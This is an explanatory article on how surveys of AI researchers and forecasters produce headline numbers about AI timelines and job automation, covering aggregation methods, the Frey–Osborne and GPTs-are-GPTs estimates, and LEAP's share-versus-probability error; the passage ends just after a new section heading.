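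Two surveys can give very different impressions of the same profession. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title's question with "our survey suggests not", citing a University College London team's survey of more than 4,000 researchers. AI Impacts fairly objects that only 4 per cent of those invited responded. But AI Impacts and the UCL team also asked different questions, and a researcher can easily think that extinction has a 5 per cent chance without ranking it high on a list of concerns.

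### How old the answers are

The dates 2047 and 2116 reflect what researchers believed in October 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half of those questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That finding is about what researchers want to happen, so it can't be used to update either date.

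Researchers would probably name earlier dates today. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that progress had been faster than AI experts had expected.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more recent dates for HLMI, from a group of people who forecast AI's progress during 2025. It loosely describes them as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90 per cent by 2040. Their middle date is 17 years earlier than the AI Impacts survey's date of 2047. AI's progress in the year or so between the two surveys might explain some of that gap, but so might the choice of people. In 2023, a change in the form of the question was enough to move the date by the same 17 years.

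## How do many experts' answers become one published number?

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023 and calculated from their answers that machines will have a 50% chance of doing every human task by 2047. Possibly none of the researchers surveyed named that year. The team chose whom to ask, turned each person's three answers into a full curve, and averaged about 1,700 curves into one. Others could reasonably have chosen differently at each step, and some of those choices would have changed the forecast by decades.

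### From three answers to a curve

Suppose a researcher thinks that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 50. (These were the median answers in 2023 among respondents who were given the probabilities and asked for the number of years.) She hasn't given a probability for 30 years, or for 40 years, which other respondents were asked about. Combining everyone's answers requires each person's probability that HLMI will arrive by each year.

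Grace and colleagues filled the gaps with a gamma distribution, a family of curves defined by two numbers, one for the shape and one for the scale in years. A computer adjusts both until the curve runs as close as possible to the person's three points. A gamma curve fits the answers above very well. If its shape is 1.5 and it reaches 50 per cent at 20 years, it reaches 10 per cent at 4.9 years and 90 per cent at about 53.

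A curve with two adjustable numbers can match only two points exactly, so it fits some people's answers badly. In its reanalysis of the survey, AI Impacts describes a respondent who gave a 90 per cent chance within 150 years. The fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent, cutting the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. The fitting method minimised the squared differences between probabilities, so it counted a ten-point error near certainty as no worse than an error from 50 to 60 per cent. More than 15 per cent of the fits were extremely poor.

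This matters little for the headline forecast, which hardly moved when AI Impacts used flexible curves that pass through all three points. Its author doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Three ways to combine five experts

The method of combining the curves matters much more. For example, five experts might put the chance that AI will automate half of economically valuable work by 2030 at 5, 5, 5, 65 and 70 per cent.

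The mean, or ordinary average, is 30 per cent, and the median is 5 per cent.

A less familiar method, the geometric mean of odds, starts by converting each probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 5 per cent becomes 5/95, or about 0.053, while 65 per cent becomes 1.857 and 70 per cent 2.333. The next step is to multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

$$\left(0.0526^3 \times 1.857 \times 2.333\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.229$$

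Converting back gives a probability of 0.229/1.229, or about 19 per cent.

A headline could therefore report the same five experts' answers as 5, 19 or 30 per cent. If all five had said 30 per cent, every method would have given 30. So a reader who sees only "experts give a 30 per cent chance" can't tell whether the experts agree or are split into two camps, neither of which believes the published number.

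The methods also respond differently when one expert changes an answer. If one of the three sceptics goes down from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the median stays at 5 and the mean slips from 30 to 29, but the odds method falls from 19 to 9. If that sceptic says zero, the odds method gives zero whatever the other four answer. The median is stable when a few answers are extreme, but much less so when two camps are nearly equal in size. If one sceptic moves from 5 to 50 per cent, so does the median, while the mean rises only to 39.

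The best method depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose one expert says 1 per cent and another says 10, and you are sure that one of them is right but have no idea which. Your probability should then be the mean, 5.5 per cent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses a similar pair and argues for the mean. The odds method gives 3.2 per cent, which is closer to the more confident expert's answer. That is sensible if she knows something her colleague doesn't, but a mistake if she is overconfident.

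None of the three methods adds up the experts' separate evidence. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two experts have each found a different, independent clue that raises the chance to 80 per cent. Both say 80, so all three methods give 80. But each clue multiplies the odds by four, so someone with both clues would put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Murphy and colleagues note that averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one, and this is one reason why. They also note that the simple median has done quite well in research on combining forecasts.

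### What the choice does to a real survey

Averaging the years that experts name doesn't give a useful forecast, because there is no limit to how late a year can be, and a few very late answers can dominate the mean. In 2023 the median answer for an even chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. For a 90 per cent chance of the full automation of labour (FAOL), the mean was about a million years. Grace and colleagues therefore averaged the experts' probabilities for each year instead. For HLMI, that average reaches 50 per cent in 2047.

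The geometric mean of odds fails for a different reason. In almost any year, many respondents' curves are so close to 0 or 1 that they force the combined result to 0 or 1. A researcher could limit the damage by treating every probability below 10 per cent as 10 and every one above 90 as 90, but the result would depend heavily on where those limits were set. AI Impacts found that these particular limits give roughly the same forecast as the mean. (In the five-expert example, they raise the odds method's answer from 19 to 26 per cent.)

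The median is a serious alternative to the mean. It conveniently gives the same curve whether you combine the experts' probabilities or their years. If half of the experts give at least a 50 per cent chance by 2050, then half of them have a median year of 2050 or earlier. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey whose combined forecast is the median of the forecasters' medians.

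Using the median instead of the mean makes the combined forecast look more certain. With the mean, the chance of HLMI reaches 20 per cent by 2031 and 80 per cent by 2110, while the chance of FAOL reaches 20 per cent by 2051 and 80 per cent by 2843. The preferred version in AI Impacts' reanalysis, which uses the median and merges the two questions, reaches 20 per cent by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. Merging the questions accounts for part of the change, but the median also narrowed the forecast for each question on its own.

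In the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100, many respondents' probabilities are close to zero and many are close to one, with fewer in between. The mean falls between these two groups, and people who think full automation is centuries away can keep it below 80 per cent for hundreds of years. The median moves from the low group to the high one once the high group is a majority.

The reanalysis recommends the median with "very low" confidence that it is an improvement, and recommends with much more confidence that a chart show the range of experts' answers. A quarter of experts put the chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048 below 1 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent.

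Grace and colleagues' charts do have a shaded band around the average curve, but it shows how precisely the survey estimated the average. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more. A band wide enough to contain 95 per cent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

A combined forecast can be spread out because each expert is unsure, because the experts disagree with one another, or both. Statisticians can separate the two, using variance as the measure of spread:

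$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the experts' own variances} + \text{variance between the experts' means}$$

For an event that either happens or doesn't, a forecast of $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The mean forecast of 30 per cent in the five-expert example therefore has a total variance of $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The average of the five experts' own variances, 0.116, measures uncertainty and makes up about 55 per cent of the total. The variance between their answers, 0.094, measures disagreement and makes up the other 45 per cent. If all five had said 30 per cent, the total would still be 0.21, but all of it would be uncertainty.

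Real experts' forecasts come close to this even split. Murphy and colleagues analysed all the questions in the first three rounds of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) that let people express uncertainty. They found that individual uncertainty accounted for 49 per cent of the total variation and disagreement for 51 per cent.

The balance between experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other can change with the forecast date. When LEAP's experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, their own uncertainty accounted for 65 per cent of the variation for 2025 and 53 per cent for 2030. If the experts had all agreed on the average outcome but remained as unsure as they were, the standard deviation of the combined 2030 forecast would have been about 16 percentage points instead of 22.

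Disagreement among experts is easy to confuse with each expert's own uncertainty because the two can produce almost the same numbers. A quarter of LEAP's experts had a median forecast of 9 per cent of work hours or less for 2030, and a quarter had one of 30 per cent or more. The typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9 and 28 per cent. It is therefore true both that a quarter of experts expect 9 per cent or less, which describes disagreement, and that the typical expert sees a 25 per cent chance of 9 per cent or less, which describes uncertainty.

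### How LEAP works

LEAP has surveyed largely the same people about once a month since June 2025, and the organisers plan to continue for at least three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth round, by which time the questions had moved on to life expectancy, wealth and happiness.

Murphy and colleagues wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult. They listed about 4,000 highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks, and let the people they invited recommend others. In the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 from policy, 76 from industry, 76 computer scientists and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Most of the superforecasters qualified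 by finishing in the top 2 per cent of a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies.

People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who don't. About 28 per cent of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Many people in that movement see advanced AI as a major danger. Of the experts who responded, 8 per cent worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18 per cent of those invited.

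The researchers corrected for this by weighting the answers. If a group is twice as common among respondents as among invitees, each member's answer counts roughly half as much. The method, called raking, adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another until the panel resembles the original list on all of them. Weighting barely changed the main results, but it can correct only for characteristics that the researchers measured. If the AI company employees who expect the fastest progress are also too busy to reply, giving more weight to their colleagues' answers won't make up for the missing views.

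Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert took 44 minutes to complete one, and the median superforecaster took 90. They explain each forecast in writing, in 92 words on average, which helps the researchers find out why two people with similar knowledge give different numbers. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations.

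Asking the same people again helps show whether an average moved because people changed their minds or because different people answered. In its first and eighth rounds, LEAP asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. About three quarters of participants changed their answer by no more than one point.

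#### When the panel is its own judge

Published data can settle many of LEAP's questions, such as the one about work hours. Others have no obvious data source, so the panel's own later opinion settles them. These include the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress and the one about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Such a question combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out. Suppose an expert gives a 70 per cent chance that AGI will exist before 2100. She thinks that if it does exist, there is a 95 per cent chance that most panellists will agree, and that if it doesn't, there is a 30 per cent chance that they will wrongly say it does. Her answer to LEAP's question should be

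$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.3 \approx 0.76$$

or 76 per cent, six points higher than her forecast for AGI itself.

LEAP's organisers have good reasons for asking this way. People may still disagree about whether AGI exists long after the date in question, so nobody could score the forecasts without a judge. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, also gave titotal the example of a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking him what his colleagues will say at least produces a useful forecast.

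titotal accepts that some questions need a judge but would ask for people's own beliefs as well. A panellist who answers 50 per cent might think that the event has an even chance, or might think that the panel votes more or less at random. One number can't show which.

Another difficulty with the AGI question is that someone has to keep asking a panel until the end of the century. In practice, it probably works as a direct question about AGI with a very detailed definition.

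### Reading LEAP's forecast for AGI

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked in what year this would happen, assuming it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th percentile professional of 2025 on at least nine tenths of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

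(A footnote to the results describes the bar as "top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile in the full definition.)

This definition's limit on cost is generous enough that AGI could cost more than human workers, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper. But the quality bar is very high, because AI that merely matches a good practitioner in even one profession doesn't count as AGI.

This is very roughly comparable to automating half of work. Anthropic estimates that non-physical tasks take up 54 per cent of US working time. If AGI could do nine tenths of them in every kind of job, it could do about 49 per cent of all work. LEAP's median answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Someone who gives a 30 per cent chance of automating half of work by 2030 either expects much faster progress than LEAP's typical expert or has a lower standard of quality in mind.

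LEAP's experts give AGI about a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50 per cent chance by the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians.

An example with three experts shows how far off this can be. They give AGI a 95, 80 and 40 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Their chances of arrival by 2050, if it does arrive before 2100, are 80, 50 and 30 per cent, though not necessarily in that order. The medians are 80 and 50, and their product is 40 per cent. The true median depends on which expert gave which answer:

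| How the answers pair up | Each expert's overall chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 95 with 80, 80 with 50, 40 with 30 | 76%, 40%, 12% | 40% |
| 95 with 80, 80 with 30, 40 with 50 | 76%, 24%, 20% | 24% |
| 95 with 50, 80 with 80, 40 with 30 | 48%, 64%, 12% | 48% |

The top row is probably the most realistic, because people who are nearly certain of AGI this century are likely to expect it early. If so, 40 per cent is close to the correct figure for LEAP's experts. To confirm this, the organisers would have to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median.

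### Who counts as an expert

LEAP's superforecasters also gave AGI an 80 per cent chance before 2100, but their median year was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. This is a little surprising, since in the first three rounds superforecasters had expected slightly less progress than experts.

Experts' professions make little difference to their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Karger and colleagues found that forecasts varied far less between groups, such as AI company staff and economists, than within them.

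Choosing people from the AI safety community makes a much larger difference. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in that field estimated when AI could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2033. That is more than twenty years before the late-2050s date from LEAP's experts, even though the safety leaders' definition includes physical jobs and requires AI to be cheaper than people.

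Most of the safety leaders also named a year by which they saw a 25 per cent chance of automating nine tenths of jobs, and the median was 2030. Anyone who gives that forecast must see at least the same chance of automating half of jobs by then. In this group, a 30 per cent chance of automating half of work by 2030 would be an ordinary forecast, perhaps a cautious one.

These are the dates for an even chance in several recent surveys:

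| Who answered | What has to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, for non-physical work | 2050 if it arrives before 2100, otherwise about 2057 |
| LEAP's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI could fully automate over 90 per cent of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project's forecasters, 2025 survey | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
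| Grace and colleagues' AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |

The definitions explain some of the differences. For example, the forecasters the AI Futures Project describes had to consider only cognitive tasks, while the researchers in 2023 also had to consider plumbing and surgery. But definitions can't explain why the safety leaders expected a more demanding event so much sooner than LEAP's experts expected a less demanding one.

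Selection probably explains much of it. People who think powerful AI is coming soon have a strong reason to work on making it safe, while those who think it is a century away usually do something else. A survey of safety leaders therefore partly measures the beliefs that led them into the field. They may still be right, and they have probably thought about the question for longer than most. AI researchers have a different limitation, which is that they are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge.

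The views of AI company staff are harder to establish. Many of Anthropic's employees expect AI to be able to do most of their current work by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues report that the heads of leading AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Yet LEAP's industry members gave much the same forecasts as its economists. Anthropic's staff were thinking of their own jobs, which AI may take over sooner than most. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel's industry forecasts came mostly from people at other companies.

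## Where have shares and probabilities been confused in published forecasts?

A correct figure can still mislead people if someone reports a share as a probability, or a possibility as a prediction. This has happened to a 2013 estimate that 47 per cent of US jobs are at risk from computers, and to a 2023 estimate that language models could affect 80 per cent of US workers. LEAP's organisers also did this when they reported a "23% chance" of rapid AI progress, although they had never asked the panel for that chance.

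### 47 per cent of jobs "at risk"

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. They gave each of 702 occupations a probability that computers could take it over completely. The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

Frey and Osborne chose a threshold for the probability and reported a share. A compound forecast such as "a 30 per cent chance of automating half of work" does the reverse, since half is the chosen threshold for the share and 30 per cent is the reported probability.

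Frey and Osborne based their probabilities on judgements about 70 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked occupations they felt sure about and labelled each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They labelled 37 of the 70 as 1, according to *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019). They then described every occupation by nine ratings from O\*NET, such as how much finger dexterity, originality or negotiation it requires. The ratings represented three things that machines were bad at: handling objects in awkward conditions, being creative and dealing with people. An algorithm learned which ratings went with a 1, then estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations belonged in that group.

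To test the algorithm, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and checked it on the other half, a hundred times over. Given one occupation of each kind, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the algorithm could reproduce the group's judgements, but not that the judgements were right. Coelli and Borland doubt some of them. The group labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, for instance, although their tasks include interviewing staff and advising on an organisation's finances. (The label looks less strange now, but the question was about the technology of 2013.)

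"The Future of Employment" (2013) gave bookkeeping clerks a score of 0.98, which is the probability its algorithm assigned to the whole occupation being automatable. Readers could easily mistake this for the share of a bookkeeper's tasks that a computer could do, or the share of bookkeepers who will lose their jobs.

#### What the scores imply

The 47 per cent isn't even the share of employment that the scores would lead one to expect in automatable occupations. Another 19 per cent of employment was in a medium group, with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, and 33 per cent was in a low group. If every occupation were at the bottom of its group, the expected share would be

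$$0.47 \times 0.7 + 0.19 \times 0.3 + 0.33 \times 0 \approx 0.39$$

and if every occupation were at the top, it would be

$$0.47 \times 1 + 0.19 \times 0.7 + 0.33 \times 0.3 \approx 0.70$$

We also can't use the scores to calculate the chance that computers could do half of all jobs, because that depends on whether occupations become automatable together. Suppose the high-risk occupations all had a probability of exactly 0.7 and the rest had no chance. The headline figure would be 47 per cent whether or not the high-risk occupations became automatable together. If a single technical advance would make them all automatable, there would be a 70 per cent chance that 47 per cent of employment became automatable and a 30 per cent chance that none did. If every occupation needed its own separate advance, the share would probably be close to 33 per cent.

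### How the estimate became a forecast

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because that would depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance.

Other publications soon dropped these qualifications. Reason's *Good News* said that nearly half of US jobs were at risk of being "automated away during the next two decades", although the original study had left the period unspecified. Other researchers applied the scores to employment in Germany, Japan, South Africa and many other countries. Coelli and Borland describe the results as predictions of job losses, and counted more than 4,100 citations of the original study by August 2019.

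Osborne and Frey (2018) objected in *Automation and the future of work*. "Our study wasn't even a prediction", they wrote, adding that they had never meant to suggest an "employment apocalypse". They compared their estimate to one somebody might have made in 1900, when over 40 per cent of the workforce was in agriculture. Most of those jobs disappeared, and people found other work.

Frey and Osborne are right about what they estimated, but they caused some of the confusion themselves. Their original study suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-probability occupations going first. A high probability doesn't imply an early date, because an occupation could be almost certain to become automatable, but only in forty years. They also wrote that most transport and office support workers were "likely to be substituted by computer capital", which is hard to read as anything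 but a prediction. The Oxford Martin School, their own institution, later called the 47 per cent "a startling prediction" in *Robot-proof* (2019), and Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

Ten years after their original study, Frey and Osborne described the 47 per cent in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* as the share of jobs "exposed" to advances in machine learning and robotics. "Exposed" is better than "at risk" because it doesn't suggest that anything bad will happen. They also conceded that AI could now do some virtual social tasks and creative work that they had thought safe in 2013.

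The 47 per cent wasn't a forecast of employment, so employment figures can't prove it right or wrong, but they can show whether occupations with high scores did worse than those with low ones. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that high- and medium-risk occupations had weaker employment than low-risk ones between 2019 and 2024, although wages rose in all three groups. Coelli and Borland looked at 2013 to 2018 and found that the scores added nothing to an older method that sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. The two results are compatible, because routine jobs could have both high scores and weaker employment. Broady and colleagues conclude that measures of exposure are better at showing which occupations will be reorganised than which will shrink.

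### Why another study found 9 per cent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put the US figure at 9 per cent. They objected mainly to the assumption behind the 47 per cent estimate that everyone in an occupation does the same work.

The researchers used an international survey in which individual workers describe what they do at work. They first gave each American in the survey the Frey and Osborne scores for that person's broad group of occupations. They then fitted a model that predicts a person's score from their tasks and other characteristics, and used the predictions instead of the original scores. They kept the threshold of 0.7.

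Many people in supposedly high-risk occupations did tasks that are difficult for computers. Only 24 per cent of bookkeeping clerks, for example, do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, who had a score of 0.92, the figure is 4 per cent. Across 21 countries, the average share of high-risk jobs was also 9 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

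A later article by the same researchers, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), makes a fairer comparison, in which the US figure falls from 38 to 9 per cent. Das Progressive Zentrum explains in *No need for automation angst but automation policies* that the 38 per cent comes from the occupation-based method. Looking at individual jobs therefore accounts for 29 points of the difference between 47 and 9 per cent, and differences in the data probably account for the other nine.

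The share of jobs above a risk threshold can fall sharply while the average probability stays the same. Suppose one method gives 47 jobs in 100 a probability of 0.95 and the other 53 a probability of 0.1, while a second method gives all 100 jobs a probability of 0.5. The average is about 0.5 for both methods, but the share of high-risk jobs is 47 per cent for the first and zero for the second. So a share of high-risk jobs a fifth as large as Frey and Osborne's does not mean that computers could do only a fifth as much as they had thought.

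Something similar probably explains much of the fall to 9 per cent. The original scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, while Arntz and colleagues found fewer jobs at both extremes. A later study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is an even clearer example. It put only 14 per cent of jobs above the threshold, but Osborne and Frey point out that its median job had a 48 per cent probability of being automatable.

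Frey and Osborne also objected that the model that produced the 9 per cent figure included workers' sex, education and income, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate would appear safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. Another objection was that employers can simplify a job so that a machine can do it. Frey and Osborne later gave the example of lamplighters. Electric street lights replaced them without any machine having to carry a ladder or climb a lamppost. A researcher who had counted how many of a lamplighter's tasks a machine could do would have thought the job was safe.

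This is a good argument against treating 9 per cent as an upper limit, but it doesn't make the 47 per cent estimate more reliable, since that still depends on 70 labels and an arbitrary threshold.

Arntz and colleagues warned that their figure wasn't a forecast of job losses either, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks and new technology also creates jobs. Reason still presented it as one in the headline "Robots Will Steal Only 9 Percent of Jobs, Not 38 Percent".

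### 80 per cent of workers, 10 per cent of tasks

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that around 80 per cent of US workers could have at least 10 per cent of their tasks affected by large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. About 19 per cent could have at least half of their tasks affected.

These numbers are all shares, not probabilities. The 80 and 19 per cent are shares of workers, and the 10 per cent and the half are shares of each worker's tasks. The numbers have no date attached because the researchers did not predict how quickly the technology would develop or spread.

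A task counted as "affected", or exposed, if AI could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half with no loss of quality. A worker who only just falls within the 80 per cent might spend four hours of a 40-hour week on exposed tasks and save two of those hours. Eloundou and colleagues didn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

This is also the study whose weights for "core" and "supplemental" tasks made massage therapists look highly exposed. Its labels came from the researchers, people who had reviewed OpenAI's models, and GPT-4. The human labellers knew a lot about language models but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they had to judge many jobs they had never done.

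The "10 per cent of tasks" is a weighted count. A task counted fully if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, and half if that would need additional software. A worker could therefore reach 10 per cent with one task in ten of the first kind or two in ten of the second. The second headline figure, the share of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed, is 19 per cent with these weights, 3 per cent if only the first kind of task counts and 49 per cent if both kinds count fully.

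A reader who wants to know how much work is exposed altogether might multiply 80 per cent by 10 per cent and get 8 per cent, which is too low. The two headline figures together imply an average of at least

$$0.19 \times 0.5 + 0.61 \times 0.1 + 0.20 \times 0 \approx 0.16$$

where the 0.61 is the share of workers who have between 10 and 50 per cent of their tasks exposed. The upper limit, worked out the same way, is about 0.52. The researchers' own average across occupations was 0.30 using the human labels and 0.34 using GPT-4's.

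#### How headlines shortened it

Two shares are hard to fit into a headline. Vice's *OpenAI Research Says 80% of US Workers Will Have Jobs Impacted* leaves out the 10 per cent of tasks and changes "could" to "will". A reader would probably imagine much more than two hours saved in a week. The article itself gives the 10 per cent, and the word "impacted" comes from the paper's abstract.

The Bulwark's *Maybe AI Isn’t Coming for Everyone’s Job After All* kept the "could" but changed what it applied to. In its version, 80 per cent of jobs could have some tasks "automated", and around 20 per cent could have at least half of their workload "fully automated". This replaces a measure of time saved with a measure of work taken over, though a lawyer who drafts a letter in half the time with AI is still drafting it. That mistake is more serious than leaving out the 10 per cent.

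The NZ Herald described both this 2023 study and Frey and Osborne's 2013 study as attempts to find out how much work technology could take over if cost were no obstacle. That description fits the 2013 study fairly well. It fits the 2023 study less well, because a task could count as exposed even if a person still had to do half of it.

Euronews (2023) summarized the paper briefly and accurately. It gave both shares in one sentence, kept the word "could", and mentioned that the researchers didn't regard their paper as a prediction.

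The study's list of the most exposed occupations has also spread widely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that newspapers and a US Senate committee staff report, among others, have mentioned it.

### A "23 per cent chance" of rapid progress

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that LEAP's average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer.

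Bouchard, who had already criticised the scenarios as possible anchors, noticed that the survey hadn't asked for a probability. It had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching the general level of AI progress". It is easy to confuse three questions here:

- Will AI progress be rapid?
- Will most panellists say that it was rapid?
- What percentage of panellists will say that it was rapid?

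LEAP asked the last of these questions. Its organisers reported the answers as if they had asked the first, and a footnote in their report described the second. Lay readers make similar mistakes in experiments, but the organisers were specialists describing their own survey.

Bouchard compared the problem to an election. If a forecaster expects Joe Biden to win 55 per cent of the vote, Biden's chance of winning might be 70 or 90 per cent rather than 55, depending on how sure the forecaster is about the vote.

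#### One expert, three answers

The blogger titotal worked through an example with only two outcomes, rapid and not rapid. An expert gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. If it happens, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that most of the panel will say so. If it doesn't, she thinks there is still a 20 per cent chance that most of the panel will say it did. Her probability that most panellists will choose "rapid" is

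$$0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$$

or 36 per cent, although she gives rapid progress itself only 23.

For the question that LEAP asked, she also needs to estimate the number of votes. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and she expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The average number of votes is

$$0.23 \times 49 + 0.77 \times 13 \approx 21$$

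which is 37 per cent of the panel. The median is 13 votes, or 23 per cent, because she gives that outcome a 77 per cent chance. (titotal's post has 20 and 11 votes, which seem to be slips in the arithmetic.)

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Will progress be rapid? | 23% |
| Will most panellists say so? | 36% |
| What percentage of panellists will say so, on average? | 37% |
| What percentage will say so, as a median? | 23% |

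The first and last answers match only by coincidence. If she gave rapid progress a 40 per cent chance instead, the median would still be 13 votes.

Whether a respondent should give the average or the median of her probability distribution depends on the scoring. LEAP penalised the square of each error, so the average was the best answer. If it had penalised the absolute size of the error, the median would have been best. Few respondents are likely to have thought about this while reading a question three and a half pages long.

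We also can't calculate a probability from the published 23 per cent. An expert who expected the votes in the example would give an average as low as 23 per cent only if she thought rapid progress had almost no chance. Another expert might expect 60 per cent of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happened, and nobody to report it if it didn't. He would answer 23 per cent if he gave rapid progress a 38 per cent chance.

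Some respondents probably answered a different question from the one they were asked, and at least one, a superforecaster, later said he had. If many others instead gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original "23% chance" may have been closer to what they believed than the question's wording suggests, but nobody can tell how many did.

#### The researchers' defence

Connacher Murphy defended reporting the answers as probabilities, because the panel's later votes give LEAP a way to score them and reward accuracy.

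The percentage of votes and the probability are sometimes the same. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Nearly all will say yes or nearly all will say no, so Bouchard thought that someone who saw a 51 per cent chance of an eruption should answer 100 per cent, and someone who saw a 49 per cent chance should answer zero. That is right for a person who reports the likelier result, but under LEAP's scoring the best answers are 51 and 49 per cent, the same as the probabilities.

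But AI progress is much harder to recognise than a volcanic eruption. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened in 2025, while Bouchard considered it very unlikely even by 2030. The panellists disagree so much about the descriptions that they will probably split whatever happens, and the share of votes for a scenario won't equal its probability.

Ezra Karger replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, and that the criticism did not greatly affect them. titotal accepted this but thought the question still mattered, because only a handful of the survey's 18 questions were about AI progress in general and the organisers had featured this one in their announcement.

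#### The correction

By 2 December 2025, Bouchard found that the organisers had changed the wording in both the report and the online announcement. In the new version, the average expert thinks that 23 per cent of LEAP panellists will say that the rapid scenario is the closest match. This is accurate, but it no longer answers the question most readers care about.

titotal proposed asking for more than one number. Panellists would first give their own probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then give the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and estimate what percentage of the panel would agree with them if progress really were rapid, and likewise for the other scenarios. LEAP could score the answers about the panel and report the panellists' own probabilities as what they believe. If this made the survey too long, titotal would drop one of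 the two questions about the panel. Even the shorter version would have been enough to avoid the mistake, since the organisers would have had a real probability to report.

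## How do lay readers understand such forecasts, and what do they do with them?

LEAP's organisers confused a share with a probability when describing their own survey, so people who rarely see such forecasts probably sometimes confuse the two as well. In studies of how the public reads forecasts of rain, elections and basketball games, many participants misunderstood the numbers. It is less clear what readers do with forecasts about AI. In one experiment, people who read that AI would soon replace workers wanted much the same policies as people who had read nothing.

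### A 30 per cent chance of rain

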